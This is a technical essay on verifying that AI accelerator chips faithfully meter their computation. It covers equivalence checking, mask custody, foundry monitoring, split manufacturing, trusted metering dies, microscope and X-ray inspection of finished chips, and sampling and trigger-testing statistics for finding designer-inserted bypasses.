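But both mathematical projects began with a statement that experts had agreed on long before. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and a reader can see at once that this is the right theorem. No such agreed statement exists for "this accelerator cannot compute without being metered". Someone has to decide what counts as an operation, which circuits can perform one and which assumptions are fair. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't improve the set of properties to be proved, which Guo and colleagues call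 the most important component of their arrangement.

A solver can help with part of this choice by running the two-chip test of a specification, which checks whether two chips that both satisfy the claims, start with the same count and perform the same operations could ever sign different readings. Claims 1 to 3 together rule this out. Without claim 2, one chip might rewind its counter while the array was idle, so the test would reveal that a claim was missing. It would not reveal a second array that `ops` leaves out, because the test covers only the signals in the claims. To find that array, engineers have to go back to the map of the chip and account for every circuit that can do arithmetic.

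## Controlling the path from approved design to manufactured chip

A proof about the RTL applies to the finished chip only if every later step preserves the circuit's behaviour, and the designer runs or pays for all of those steps. At each step, the verifier can repeat the work, compare the input with the output, or send an observer to watch.

| Step | What happens | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
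| Synthesis | Software turns the RTL into a netlist | Re-run it; prove that the netlist behaves like the RTL |
| Test logic | Software adds wiring for factory tests | Compare the netlists with test mode off; prove the four claims again with it on |
| Placement and routing | Software positions the gates and adds wires, clock lines and signal boosters | Prove that the final netlist still matches; recover the circuit from the drawing and compare it |
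| Mask making | The mask maker adjusts the shapes so that they print correctly | Hash the layout file; witness the conversion |
| Fabrication | The foundry prints the wafers | Track the masks; count the wafers; pick sample chips |

### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. The software pairs each register in one description with its counterpart in the other, then compares the logic that feeds each pair. If paired registers start with the same value and always receive the same next value, the two circuits never diverge. Because each pair is a small, separate problem, the method works on designs far too large for model checking.

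Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra, in *Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra*, do the comparison with ordinary algebra. They treat 0 and 1 as numbers and write each gate as a formula:

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = xy
- x OR y = x + y − xy

Suppose the example accelerator's counter should advance when either half of the array is working, so the RTL says x OR y. Synthesis software might build this from two NOT gates and a NAND gate (an AND followed by a NOT). The netlist then computes

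1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − xy.

This is the formula for OR, so subtracting one from the other leaves zero, and the two versions agree for every input.

Now suppose someone edits the netlist so that the counter stops whenever a test signal t is 1. The netlist then computes (x + y − xy)(1 − t), and subtracting this from the RTL's formula leaves (x + y − xy)t. The remainder is nonzero, meaning the two versions differ, exactly when t is 1 and at least one half of the array is working. To narrow the search for the edit, Farahmandi and colleagues rule out any gate that also belongs to a part of the circuit that matched the RTL.

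The method needs a trusted reference. The approved RTL can serve as one, even though the designer wrote it, because the aim at this stage is only to detect changes made after approval.

Farahmandi and colleagues also assume that the registers in the two versions correspond and that nobody has used retiming, which moves registers to speed up a circuit. Sequential equivalence checking relaxes these assumptions by comparing behaviour over many cycles, but it takes much more computation. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Ensuring Trust Of Third-Party Hardware Design With Constrained Sequential Equivalence Checking* (2012), combined this kind of checking with automatic test generation. On a set of hard-to-verify designs, the method either cleared the suspect design of functional changes or returned a short list of suspicious signals. A verifier can avoid most of this difficulty by having the designer agree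 not to retime the meter.

### What a match can miss

A bypass already in the approved RTL will pass every comparison. RTL can also mark a value as "don't care", which lets the synthesis software choose 0 or 1. The checker accepts either choice, so the meter's RTL should contain no such values.

Test logic is meant to change what a circuit does, so engineers usually keep test mode off when they compare the versions with and without that logic. Farahmandi and colleagues drop test-chain registers from their list of suspects because the registers' structure is easy to recognise. Because claim 4 covers factory tests, the verifier has to prove all four claims again on the netlist that includes the test logic, with test mode on.

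Equivalence checking also treats gates as perfect switches. Real gates have voltages, delays and leakage, and a circuit that exploits these analogue effects can match its netlist logically but still behave differently. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to confirm that the layout contains no analogue additions. The verifier should also run a timing analysis to confirm that the counter keeps up at every clock speed and voltage the chip allows.

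A match applies only to the files that were compared. Engineers routinely make small late edits to a layout, so the last comparison has to use the exact file that goes to the mask maker.

### Trusting the design software

Equivalence checking means the verifier doesn't have to trust the synthesis software, because if that software inserted a bypass, the netlist would no longer match the RTL. The verifier does have to trust the checker, so it should get its own copy from the vendor rather than use the designer's. A second checker from another company would also help, because two programs from one vendor may share the code that reads RTL, including any bugs in it.

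Another approach would be to re-run all the design software and check whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computing and may not be repeatable. Placement software searches a huge number of arrangements, often on many processor cores at once. If the cores finish in a different order the second time, a small early difference can grow into a different layout. Both layouts may be correct, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

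Computing costs may be a smaller obstacle than reproducing the original result. If a full run used 50,000 cores for a week at five cents per core-hour, it would cost $420,000, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading chip. Making the software work in a fixed order can make its results repeatable but slows it down, and a re-run still wouldn't reproduce engineers' manual edits.

Witnessing the designer's final run is more practical. The designer would start from the files both sides have hashed and use computers both sides have inspected. Both sides would then sign a hash of the resulting layout.

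The verifier can then run a layout-versus-schematic check, which chip companies already do before tape-out. The software identifies the transistors and wires in the layout, works out the circuit they form and compares it with the netlist. Layout files often show standard gates and memories only as labelled boxes, which the foundry or a supplier fills in later. The verifier also needs the contents of those boxes, because otherwise the check covers only the wiring between them.

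### Keeping track of the masks

A mask looks different from the layout it came from because printing blurs very small shapes, and the mask maker distorts them in advance to compensate. Comparing the mask directly with the layout would require the foundry's correction recipe, which is a trade secret. It is easier to check the file that arrives at the mask maker. If its hash matches the approved file's hash, the files are the same. If not, software can list every shape that differs. An observer can then watch the file being converted into the mask.

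The foundry uses the same masks on many wafers, so guarding them protects the whole production run. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and changing a single wiring mask can reconnect parts of the circuit, as chip companies often do to fix bugs. Custody therefore has to cover every mask, including replacements for damaged ones.

Foundries normally store the masks, and the verifier could leave them at the foundry in sealed, numbered containers. The verifier would also need a log of which mask printed each layer of each wafer. The designer could then make a second variant of the chip only by using a mask or wafer missing from the log. A chip the size of an H100 nearly fills its mask, so all the chips printed from one set of masks come from the same drawing. Smaller chips may share a mask with other designs, so the verifier would have to check every position on the mask.

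Even with these controls, the verifier has to examine finished chips. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, by Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, found that even highly optimised layouts remained partly vulnerable to additions at the foundry.

### Observing the foundry and choosing chips at random

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose monitoring chip factories with inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. Inspectors would also evaluate the chip designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips implement them. Scher and Thiergart think factory monitoring could be in place within a year, without any major technical advance. But they assume political will on the scale of the US response to the 9/11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

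They were thinking of agreements between states. A regulator checking one company might find it easier to compel that company to cooperate, but harder to get into the foundry, which may be in another country and has to protect its other customers' secrets.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has a more detailed plan for making guarantee processors. Manufacturing equipment would be locked to the approved design, and an international representative would have to authorise any other design. Each bloc of countries could keep an observer on site. Finished chips would go in tamper-evident packaging to randomly assigned test facilities run by someone other than the manufacturer.

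A log of masks and wafers is more realistic for an accelerator than locking the equipment, because a leading-edge foundry switches between many customers' designs. Locking seems plausible on a line that makes only one small chip design.

The designer is the customer for every chip, so it would not help to give each customer a random mix of devices, which the same plan proposes to keep anyone from buying up a compromised batch. The verifier must choose its samples before the chips leave the foundry. The foundry could first sign a list of every wafer and chip position. The verifier and the designer would each commit to a secret number, then reveal both numbers and combine them to pick the samples, so that neither could steer the choice alone.

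Some samples could come from unfinished wafers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests examining chips midway through production, before later layers cover the lower ones.

Observers at one foundry can't detect production elsewhere. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier system that concentrated on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The equivalent for chips would be a second, undeclared production run at another foundry. Few companies can make leading-edge chips, so the verifier could ask each of them for a signed list of the designs it has made for the company under inspection.

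### Why split manufacturing gives little protection here

Split manufacturing divides a chip between two foundries so that neither has the whole design. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers. A second foundry, which the designer trusts and which may use older equipment, adds the upper wiring. The first foundry has the gates but not all the connections between them, which makes it harder to copy the chip or find a good place for a trojan.

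*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed split manufacturing to the US defence research agency DARPA around 2006. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, later took it up in its Trusted Integrated Chips programme. Test chips worked with almost no manufacturing faults and about a 5% loss of performance.

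Researchers often measure the security of a split chip by the share of hidden connections an attacker can recover. Design software usually places connected gates close together, so an attacker can start by joining loose ends that are near each other. In the studies that Perez and Pagliarini review, an early attack of this kind recovered 94% of the hidden connections in a circuit of about 3,500 gates. A later method recovered 17% in a circuit of about 94,000 gates, and a machine-learning method recovered less than 3% in a circuit of 847,000 gates.

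Size is not a reliable defence, though. Another attack ignored distance and used a solver to find connections consistent with the chip's behaviour. It recovered a circuit logically equivalent to the 94,000-gate original. Defenders have responded by moving gates away from their natural positions, lifting more wires into the hidden layers and disguising parts of the layout.

Splitting is harder at advanced nodes (the newest manufacturing processes) because the layers from the two foundries have to line up. Where they meet, the lower wire must be at least as wide as the vertical connector that lands on it, plus a safety margin on each side:

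wire width ≥ connector width + 2 × margin.

If the second foundry's connectors are 100 nanometres wide and need a 20-nanometre margin on each side, the wire they land on must be at least 140 nanometres wide. The finest wires on a leading-edge chip are under 20 nanometres wide, so an older foundry could take over only several layers up. Splitting the chip that high leaves much less to hide. In one test circuit, a split at the eighth wiring layer left only 1.2% as many loose ends as a split at the second.

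Splitting fabrication between two foundries at a low wiring layer hides more of the design but also disrupts it. Memory blocks typically use four or five wiring layers, so engineers would have to redesign them, and accelerators contain a lot of memory. The two foundries would also have to be willing to work on each other's wafers.

None of this secrecy works against the designer, which wrote the RTL, drew the layout and has the complete netlist. Perez and Pagliarini say that an attacker with the netlist "completely nullifies" the protection. If the designer put a bypass in the design, each foundry would make its half of it.

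Even the best-defended versions have this weakness. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) presents what it describes as the first formally secure scheme. The upper wiring supplies a secret key that makes the circuit work, but in the case considered here, the suspected designer would choose that key.

If the second foundry worked for the verifier, it could at least refuse to add any upper wiring that wasn't in the approved layout. But this would not stop a bypass that used only the lower layers, because the second foundry doesn't make those.

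### A metering die from a trusted maker

A more useful division would put the meter on a separate piece of silicon, or die, made by a manufacturer the verifier trusts and packaged with the accelerator. *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (2019) tested a similar division by assigning one sensitive block to a trusted 90-nanometre foundry and the rest of the chip to an untrusted 45-nanometre one. A meter is simple enough to be made with an old process, and the verifier could oversee its design and manufacture from the start.

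The difficulty is making the main die depend on the metering die. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) describes a proposal by Sherwood and colleagues to stack a control die on top of a computing die and route critical signals through it. The computing die can work without the control die, which is convenient for a manufacturer but makes the design unsuitable for metering, because the designer could route some signals through the metering die and let others bypass it. *3D Integration* (2019) similarly warns that anyone involved in designing or making a chip could alter monitoring interfaces built into it.

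Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) also note in *2.5D Root of Trust* that a separate security die has only the information that other dies send it. They prefer to build the root of trust into the interposer, which all traffic between dies has to cross, and to have a trusted foundry make the interposer with a 65- or 90-nanometre process. The interposer checks every memory request and attaches the sender's identity to each message, so a die can't pose as another.

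In tests on a 64-core processor design, one set of checks slowed ordinary programs by about 4% on average. Programs with heavy memory traffic slowed more, which suggests that the checks may slow accelerators more too. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to monitor the links between an AI chip and its memory, because the links carry terabytes per second and the memory is in the same package as the chip.

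Controlling the memory still wouldn't give an accurate count of operations. A chip like the H100 has 50 megabytes of cache (fast memory on the main die), enough to hold two 4,000-by-4,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers and their product, which together take up 48 megabytes. Multiplying the matrices takes 2 × 4,000³, or 128 billion, operations, about 65 microseconds of work at the H100's peak speed. Moving the 48 megabytes to or from main memory takes about 14 microseconds, so the memory link could be idle for more than three-quarters of the time while the array works at full speed.

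A trusted interposer is better at denying service, because the weights of a leading model are far too large for the cache and a main die without access to memory could not train one. The verifier could allow memory access only until the budget runs out, and use memory traffic as a rough check on the operation count.

The main die's power use would provide another check. Williams and colleagues place voltage regulators in the interposer to improve the power supply. If those regulators were the main die's only source of power, the trusted maker could measure how much power the die used and cut off the supply. This would also give only an approximate count of the die's arithmetic, but the die can't do arithmetic without drawing current. Inspectors would have to confirm that the package has no other power or data connections to the main die, and watch the packaging firm join the approved parts.

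The designer may distrust such a die as much as the verifier distrusts the accelerator, since a flaw in it could shut down the company's machines or leak its data. The remedy could be to install more than one die and compare their outputs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests this for guarantee processors, with two rival blocs supplying one each. Here, the designer and the verifier would each supply a meter, and both meters would have to receive the same signals from a source that neither side could alter.

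### Who else would have to know

Baker and colleagues interviewed someone with experience in hardware manufacturing who said that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks. The process leaves a paper trail and requires several layers of approval, some enforced by software, and the manufacturer tests the chips for anomalies. This is reassuring about late changes, but a bypass in the original RTL goes through the same process as part of the approved design, so nobody at the foundry needs to know about it.

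| Bypass | Who would have to take part | Who might hold evidence without realising it |
|---|---|---|
| Written into the approved RTL | A few engineers and whoever approves their code | Test engineers; the design partner |
| Added to the netlist or layout after approval | Whoever makes the edit and whoever releases the file | The design partner; the mask maker |
| A second set of masks for some chips | Whoever orders it | The mask maker; foundry planners; the packaging firm |
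| A copied signing key | Whoever generates or loads the keys | Possibly nobody |

A design partner such as Broadcom might have the netlist for months and still not recognise a bypass, because an extra route to the array looks like any other wiring to someone who doesn't know the meter's specification. But the partner could easily say how many different netlists and layouts it handled, and give the hash of each. The verifier should ask every contractor factual questions like these, since people can answer them truthfully without deciding whether their customer has done anything wrong.

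The number of insiders can greatly affect the chance that someone reports the bypass. If each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, five insiders would give about a 10% chance of at least one report, and 100 would give about 87%. In practice, their decisions wouldn't be independent, because the designer would choose people it trusted. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could keep the group small, well vetted and under surveillance.

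A bypass is harder to keep secret once the company uses it on a large scale. The people who train a model know roughly how much computation it took, so they could recognize a meter reading that was too low. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. They suggest letting employees confidentially view some of what their employer has declared. An engineer on the training team who saw the declared totals could notice a discrepancy without knowing anything about the chip's circuits.

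Automation may reduce the number of potential witnesses. OpenAI's models already helped to design Jalapeño, and AI systems are taking over more of the work of training models. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. The company could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it.

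## Comparing manufactured chips with the approved design

Mask logs and observers can show that the foundry followed the agreed procedure, but they provide little evidence of what it printed. To find that out, the verifier has to take some finished chips apart and compare the silicon with the approved layout.

### Exposing and photographing the circuit

The smallest features on an advanced chip are far smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so an optical microscope can't resolve them. Laboratories instead use a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image one pixel at a time. This shows little of what is below the surface, and the transistors are under a stack of wiring layers, so the laboratory has to expose them first.

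To delayer a chip, a technician removes the package, photographs the top wiring layer, polishes or etches it away, and repeats this for each layer down to the transistors. This produces a picture of every wire, but the work is slow and delicate. Polishing slightly too deep on one side ruins part of the next layer before anyone has photographed it.

Working from the back is quicker. The technician mills away most of the silicon base and dissolves the rest, which exposes the underside of the transistors and the lowest connectors but leaves the wiring above them hidden. Both methods destroy the chip.

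At this magnification, one image covers only a tiny patch, so the laboratory takes many overlapping images and software stitches them together. Researchers in Bochum, Germany, joined 4,225 images of one small chip (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, 2023).

The software then lines up the stitched picture with the layout. Images from the back are mirrored, so it flips them first. Rotating and scaling the picture doesn't make it fit, because small stitching errors leave it slightly wider at one end. In the Bochum study, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) corrected this with the kind of transformation used to straighten a photograph of a page taken at an angle.

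Once the picture is lined up with the layout, the layout supplies a label for every standard cell in the picture. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as a single logic gate, and design software builds most of a chip's logic by placing these cells in rows. Filler cells, which contain no logic, close the gaps. Inspectors can then check each cell for logic where the layout has filler and for logic cells of the wrong type.

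### Recovering the wiring

A bypass could also consist of the right cells with the wrong connections. To check them, the laboratory needs images of every wiring layer. Software traces the outlines of the wires and vias (the vertical connectors between layers), converts them into shapes in the same format as the layout, and stacks the layers. Following each wire through the stack gives a netlist of the chip as the foundry made it.

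Commercial tools for comparing layouts are designed for files that include transistors, but a layout recovered from pictures of a chip's metal has none. In *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, Harris, Larson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States extended these tools to compare only the connections.

A verifier with the approved layout can often check a chip without recovering its netlist. If every cell and wire is where the layout shows it, the circuit should be the same. A recovered netlist is most useful where images of the chip differ from the layout, because an engineer can use it to work out what the difference does.

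### A trial with 40 planted changes

Puschner and colleagues had four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes (smaller numbers mean newer generations), and their design files. Because they couldn't alter the finished chips, a "red team" altered the design files instead. A "blue team" then looked for places where the chips and files differed, without knowing where the changes had been made.

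The study's public data set, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, has ten changes in the design file for each chip. In four places, the altered file has filler where the chip has a logic cell, as if someone had added logic at the foundry. In the other six, the file has a different logic cell of the same size, as if someone had replaced the original. Across the four chips, 40 of 3,410,580 cells were changed, or about 0.001%.

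The blue team's software looked for added cells by searching the supposed filler for vias. It looked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of another cell that had the same label.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area compared | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
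| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Software run time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes: all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The team also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust or debris was a common cause, affecting 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum says a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, and suggests using a clean room and a microscope designed for chips.

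The trial's detection rate of 37 out of 40 is not a reliable estimate of the chance of catching a deliberate bypass, because the red team chose positions at random, whereas a real adversary would choose the changes that are hardest to see. But a bypass that needed several altered cells would give inspectors several chances to notice it. The team also imaged only the cell layer, so the trial did not test how well inspectors would detect altered wiring.

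More importantly, Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout could be trusted and that the threat came from manufacturing or transport. A comparison like theirs therefore can't detect a bypass that the designer put in the approved files.

### Better software and look-alike cells

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor images or from the cells themselves. The original software used the first example of each cell type as its reference, so a flaw in that image could spoil every comparison. Dorschel and colleagues instead built each reference from 50 examples and kept only the vias that most of the examples shared. Their software flagged a cell only if its vias matched another cell type clearly better than the type on its label.

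This method found all six replaced cells on every chip, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms about replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misclassified bright blemishes as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest running both methods, since they fail for different reasons.

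They also found that in every set of standard cells they studied, some cells with different functions look the same, or nearly the same, from the back, a limit that better software can't remove. Such pairs were most common at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect newer processes to be worse, although they had only one 28 nm example.

The remedy adds little overhead if the designer applies it early. Leaving the nine problem cell types out of a 28 nm processor design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and slowed it by 0.047%. If the design contains none of these cells, anyone who swaps one in later must replace a cell that looks different. A verifier could make excluding these cells a condition of approval and check for them by searching the netlist.

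Some changes leave the layout unaltered. Manufacturers dope silicon, adding small amounts of impurities to control how it conducts, and altered doping can change a circuit's behaviour without changing the shapes in an ordinary image. Special electron-microscope techniques can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult across a whole chip, so the verifier could use them only on the root of trust and the meter. A designer would also need the foundry's help to alter the doping, and has little reason to ask for it when it can write a bypass into the RTL.

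Baker and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that delayering a limited area of the chip may be enough to find trojans that rely on analogue effects.

### From one square millimetre to a whole accelerator

The 28 nm chip in the Bochum trial was tiny by the standards of AI hardware. An accelerator like the H100 covers about 800 mm². If imaging time and false alarms grow in proportion to area, the trial's figures extrapolate as follows:

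| | Trial chip, 0.96 mm² (measured) | Security block, 1 mm² (extrapolated) | Accelerator, 800 mm² (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging one layer on one microscope | 36 hours | 37 hours | 3.4 years |
| False alarms | 360 | about 370 | about 300,000 |

The false alarms may be a smaller problem than microscope time, which is harder to reduce. If a person could dismiss each alarm in ten seconds, 300,000 would take about 830 hours. Imaging a second chip would help identify the alarms caused by dust, which rarely lands in the same place twice.

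The extrapolation is also optimistic, because it covers only one layer and assumes that a leading-edge chip needs no sharper images than a 28 nm one. Halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. If the pixels must be one nanometre wide and the microscope takes two microseconds to image each one, one square millimetre takes 23 days, and one layer of an 800 mm² chip takes about 51 years.

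A small block is a much more realistic target. At the density of the 28 nm trial chip, one of Petrie's proposed security blocks, with about 10,000 gates, would fill less than 0.01 mm². The microscope could image it in about 15 minutes, though preparation takes much longer. But to rule out a decoy, the verifier also has to image the block's connections to the arithmetic array, and some of those wires may cross much of the chip.

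A separate metering die from a trusted maker would be easier still to check. It could use a 65 or 90 nm process, and the blue team found every planted change in the chips made at those sizes.

### How many chips to take apart

A bypass in the masks is in every chip printed from them, so the verifier needs to image only one chip, provided the imaging catches the change. The verifier needs to sample several chips if only some have the bypass, for instance because the designer ordered a second set of masks.

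Let p be the share of chips that someone has altered. A randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of chips are altered, 299 random chips give a 95% chance of including one. Including an altered chip isn't enough if the laboratory then fails to notice the change. If imaging catches the change with probability d, each sample exposes the bypass with probability p × d, and the formula becomes

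1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

With d at one half, the verifier needs 598 chips.

| Share of chips altered | Samples for 95% confidence if imaging never misses | Samples if imaging catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The last column assumes that misses are random, like those caused by dust. If the laboratory misses a change because two cells look alike, it will miss the same change on every chip, and examining more chips won't help. That is a good reason to ban look-alike cells before spending money on a larger sample.

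The right value of p depends on how many altered chips would be useful to the designer. At the H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, about 160 chips could perform 10^25 operations in a year, the threshold in the EU AI Act. If a company had 100,000 such chips, those 160 would be 0.16% of them, and an inspector would need to sample about 1,900 chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. Hiding a run ten times as large within a year would take ten times as many altered chips, so a sample of about 190 would give the same chance.

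Destroying 299 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $9 million. At the pace of the Bochum trial, ten microscopes would take about seven weeks to image one layer of a 1 mm² block on every chip, and about a hundred years to image that layer across the whole area of every chip.

The verifier also has to decide where to take samples from. Sampling from the foundry's signed list covers only the chips on that list. Taking some samples from machines in the data centre would also cover chips from an undeclared production run, as long as the designer can't predict which machines the inspectors will open.

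### What X-rays can see

X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle they could show its wiring and transistors without anyone removing a layer. The sharpest X-ray imaging method is ptychography, in which a narrow beam steps across the sample in overlapping spots and software computes an image from how the X-rays scatter. Until recently it could resolve details only down to about 15 nanometres, too coarse for the smallest transistors, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*.

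In 2024, a team at the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, reached a resolution of 4 nanometres and imaged part of a commercial chip from the 7 nm generation. EPFL's *X-ray world record* attributes the improvement mainly to shorter exposures and a better algorithm. The new method was also 170 times faster than before, recording about 14,000 resolution elements (in effect, three-dimensional pixels) a second.

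That speed is still far too low for a whole accelerator. If the circuits and wiring are five micrometres thick, one square millimetre contains about 78 trillion cubes four nanometres wide, and recording them at 14,000 a second would take nearly 180 years. A small block would take much less time. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a density that advanced chips now exceed, a block of 40,000 transistors would measure about 20 by 20 micrometres and take 26 days. Both times are extrapolations and assume that the equipment could keep up its record speed.

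Chips are also hard to scan with ordinary tomography, which rotates the sample, because X-rays can't easily cross a wide, flat chip edge-on. Laminography tilts the chip so that the beam always crosses it at an angle. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites a demonstration by Holler and colleagues that reached a resolution of 18.9 nm on chips made with 16 nm technology. Such a scan uses a few thousand viewing angles, with several hundred beam positions at each.

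Laboratory X-ray machines are easier to access but much less sharp. Most commercial ones resolve between 300 nanometres and one micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). The study used a new detector to image 160-nanometre features in a region of a chip that had taken about 240 hours to image with the same machine's previous detector. Even that resolution is too coarse for transistors or the finest wires. These machines could still be useful for inspecting the package, where the connections between dies are many times larger and inspectors need to rule out undeclared power or data links around a metering die.

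### Whether anyone can verify a finished chip

Two studies of international AI agreements appear to disagree about whether manufactured chips can be verified. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), a group led from the University of Oxford, conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifying a finished semiconductor doesn't appear feasible beyond a certain level of miniaturisation and complexity. They know of no non-destructive way to image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and destructive inspection leaves a chip unusable. They add that there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so testing dozens of chips can't guarantee that the others are clean.

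Baker and colleagues, at RAND, treat the same task as expensive and technically ambitious but possible. They suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module, and working in parallel to save time. A laboratory could image many sampled chips at once. It could split one layer among several electron beams, or perhaps slice the chip into pieces. It could also strip copies of the chip to different depths, one for each layer, and image all the layers at the same time.

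Imaging in parallel takes less time, but the amount of imaging stays the same. By the earlier extrapolation, 100 microscopes could cover one layer of an accelerator in about 12 days, compared with 3.4 years for one microscope. RAND cites a machine with 260,000 beams to show what many beams can do, but it writes masks and doesn't inspect chips.

Using a different copy for each layer can require many more chips, depending on where the bypass is. If it is in the masks, every copy contains it, and 20 chips are enough for a 20-layer design. If only 1% of chips are altered, and only in one layer, the laboratory can find the bypass only by imaging that layer of an altered chip. The chance of finding it in any one chip is then 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 100 when every layer of each chip is imaged, so the verifier needs 5,990 chips instead of 299. The number of layer images is almost the same,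 but the cost of the destroyed chips rises from $9 million to $180 million.

Much of the disagreement is about what verification must achieve. Harack and colleagues are right that no sample can prove that a particular chip in use is clean. Baker and colleagues want a high probability of catching large-scale cheating. In a note, Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection can significantly limit cheating that requires many altered chips. They consider it inadequate where a single altered device would be enough, such as one that gives an outsider access to sensitive data inside a secure cluster. Metering is mostly a case where random inspection helps, because one unmetered chip among 100,000 adds very little computation.

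The two groups also differ on how practical the laboratory work is. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear whether even destructive inspection is feasible for leading-edge chips, and they expect foundries and chip designers to resist any process that could expose their trade secrets. They would rather have the parties build the trusted chips together, or leave the advanced chip outside the trusted boundary and rely on simpler ones that inspectors can check. Simpler chips would be slower, which is a much bigger problem for an accelerator than for a meter.

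Even when the designer is honest, Dorschel and colleagues would start with measures cheaper than electron-microscope inspection: controlling access to the design files, logging every change, excluding look-alike cells and running electrical tests. They would add the inspection where the need for assurance justifies the expense. If the designer is a suspect, the verifier would have to control the files and logs itself.

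Harack and colleagues call for research into the practical limits of inspecting finished chips. A useful first experiment would repeat the Bochum trial on a leading-edge accelerator and check the wiring as well as the cells. The red team would know the blue team's methods and choose its changes with those methods in mind.

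## Testing chips in operation

Imaging destroys every chip it examines, but tests on working chips leave them usable, so the verifier can test as many chips as it can reach. A black-box test supplies inputs and compares the outputs with the specification, without looking inside the chip. If the counter gives a wrong reading, the verifier has found a real fault, whatever the design files contain. A correct reading is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the inputs and conditions of that test. Because chips have memory, an input that has no effect in one test may have an effect after a different series of commands.

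### How long a search for a trigger would take

Suppose a bypass in the example accelerator turns on when a command contains one particular 64-bit value. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion values a second, trying them all would take

2^64 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years.

A day of testing on one chip would have about a 1 in 210,000 chance of finding the value. With 100,000 chips, testers could try every value in about two days. But each extra bit doubles the work, so the same chips would need about 10^17 years to try every 128-bit value.

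Testing covers the manufactured chip and its actual firmware, but unlike model checking, it can't derive a bypass's trigger from the logic.

A trojan's effect is easier to observe in a meter than in most circuits. To find an ordinary trojan, a tester has to activate it and also notice its effect, which may never reach an output. A metering bypass affects the count, so after each attempt to activate it, the tester only has to give the chip some work and read the counter.

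### Tests that favour rare signals

Test designers can improve on random inputs by assuming that a trigger combines several internal signals, each of which rarely takes one of its two values. There are too many combinations to try one by one. In *MERO*, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009) calculated that even a circuit with 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals.

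The method makes each rare signal take its rare value many times, so that the combination that triggers a bypass is likely to come up by chance. It simulates the circuit with random inputs and ranks the inputs by how many rare values they produce. It then flips one bit of an input at a time and keeps any change that produces more rare values. It stops when every rare signal has taken its rare value a set number of times, such as 1,000.

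If a trigger needs q independent signals, each with probability p of taking its rare value, and the tests produce each rare value N times, the whole trigger should occur roughly

N × p^(q−1) times.

With N = 1,000 and p = 0.1, a two-signal trigger would occur about 100 times and a four-signal trigger about once. A 12-signal trigger would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring at all.

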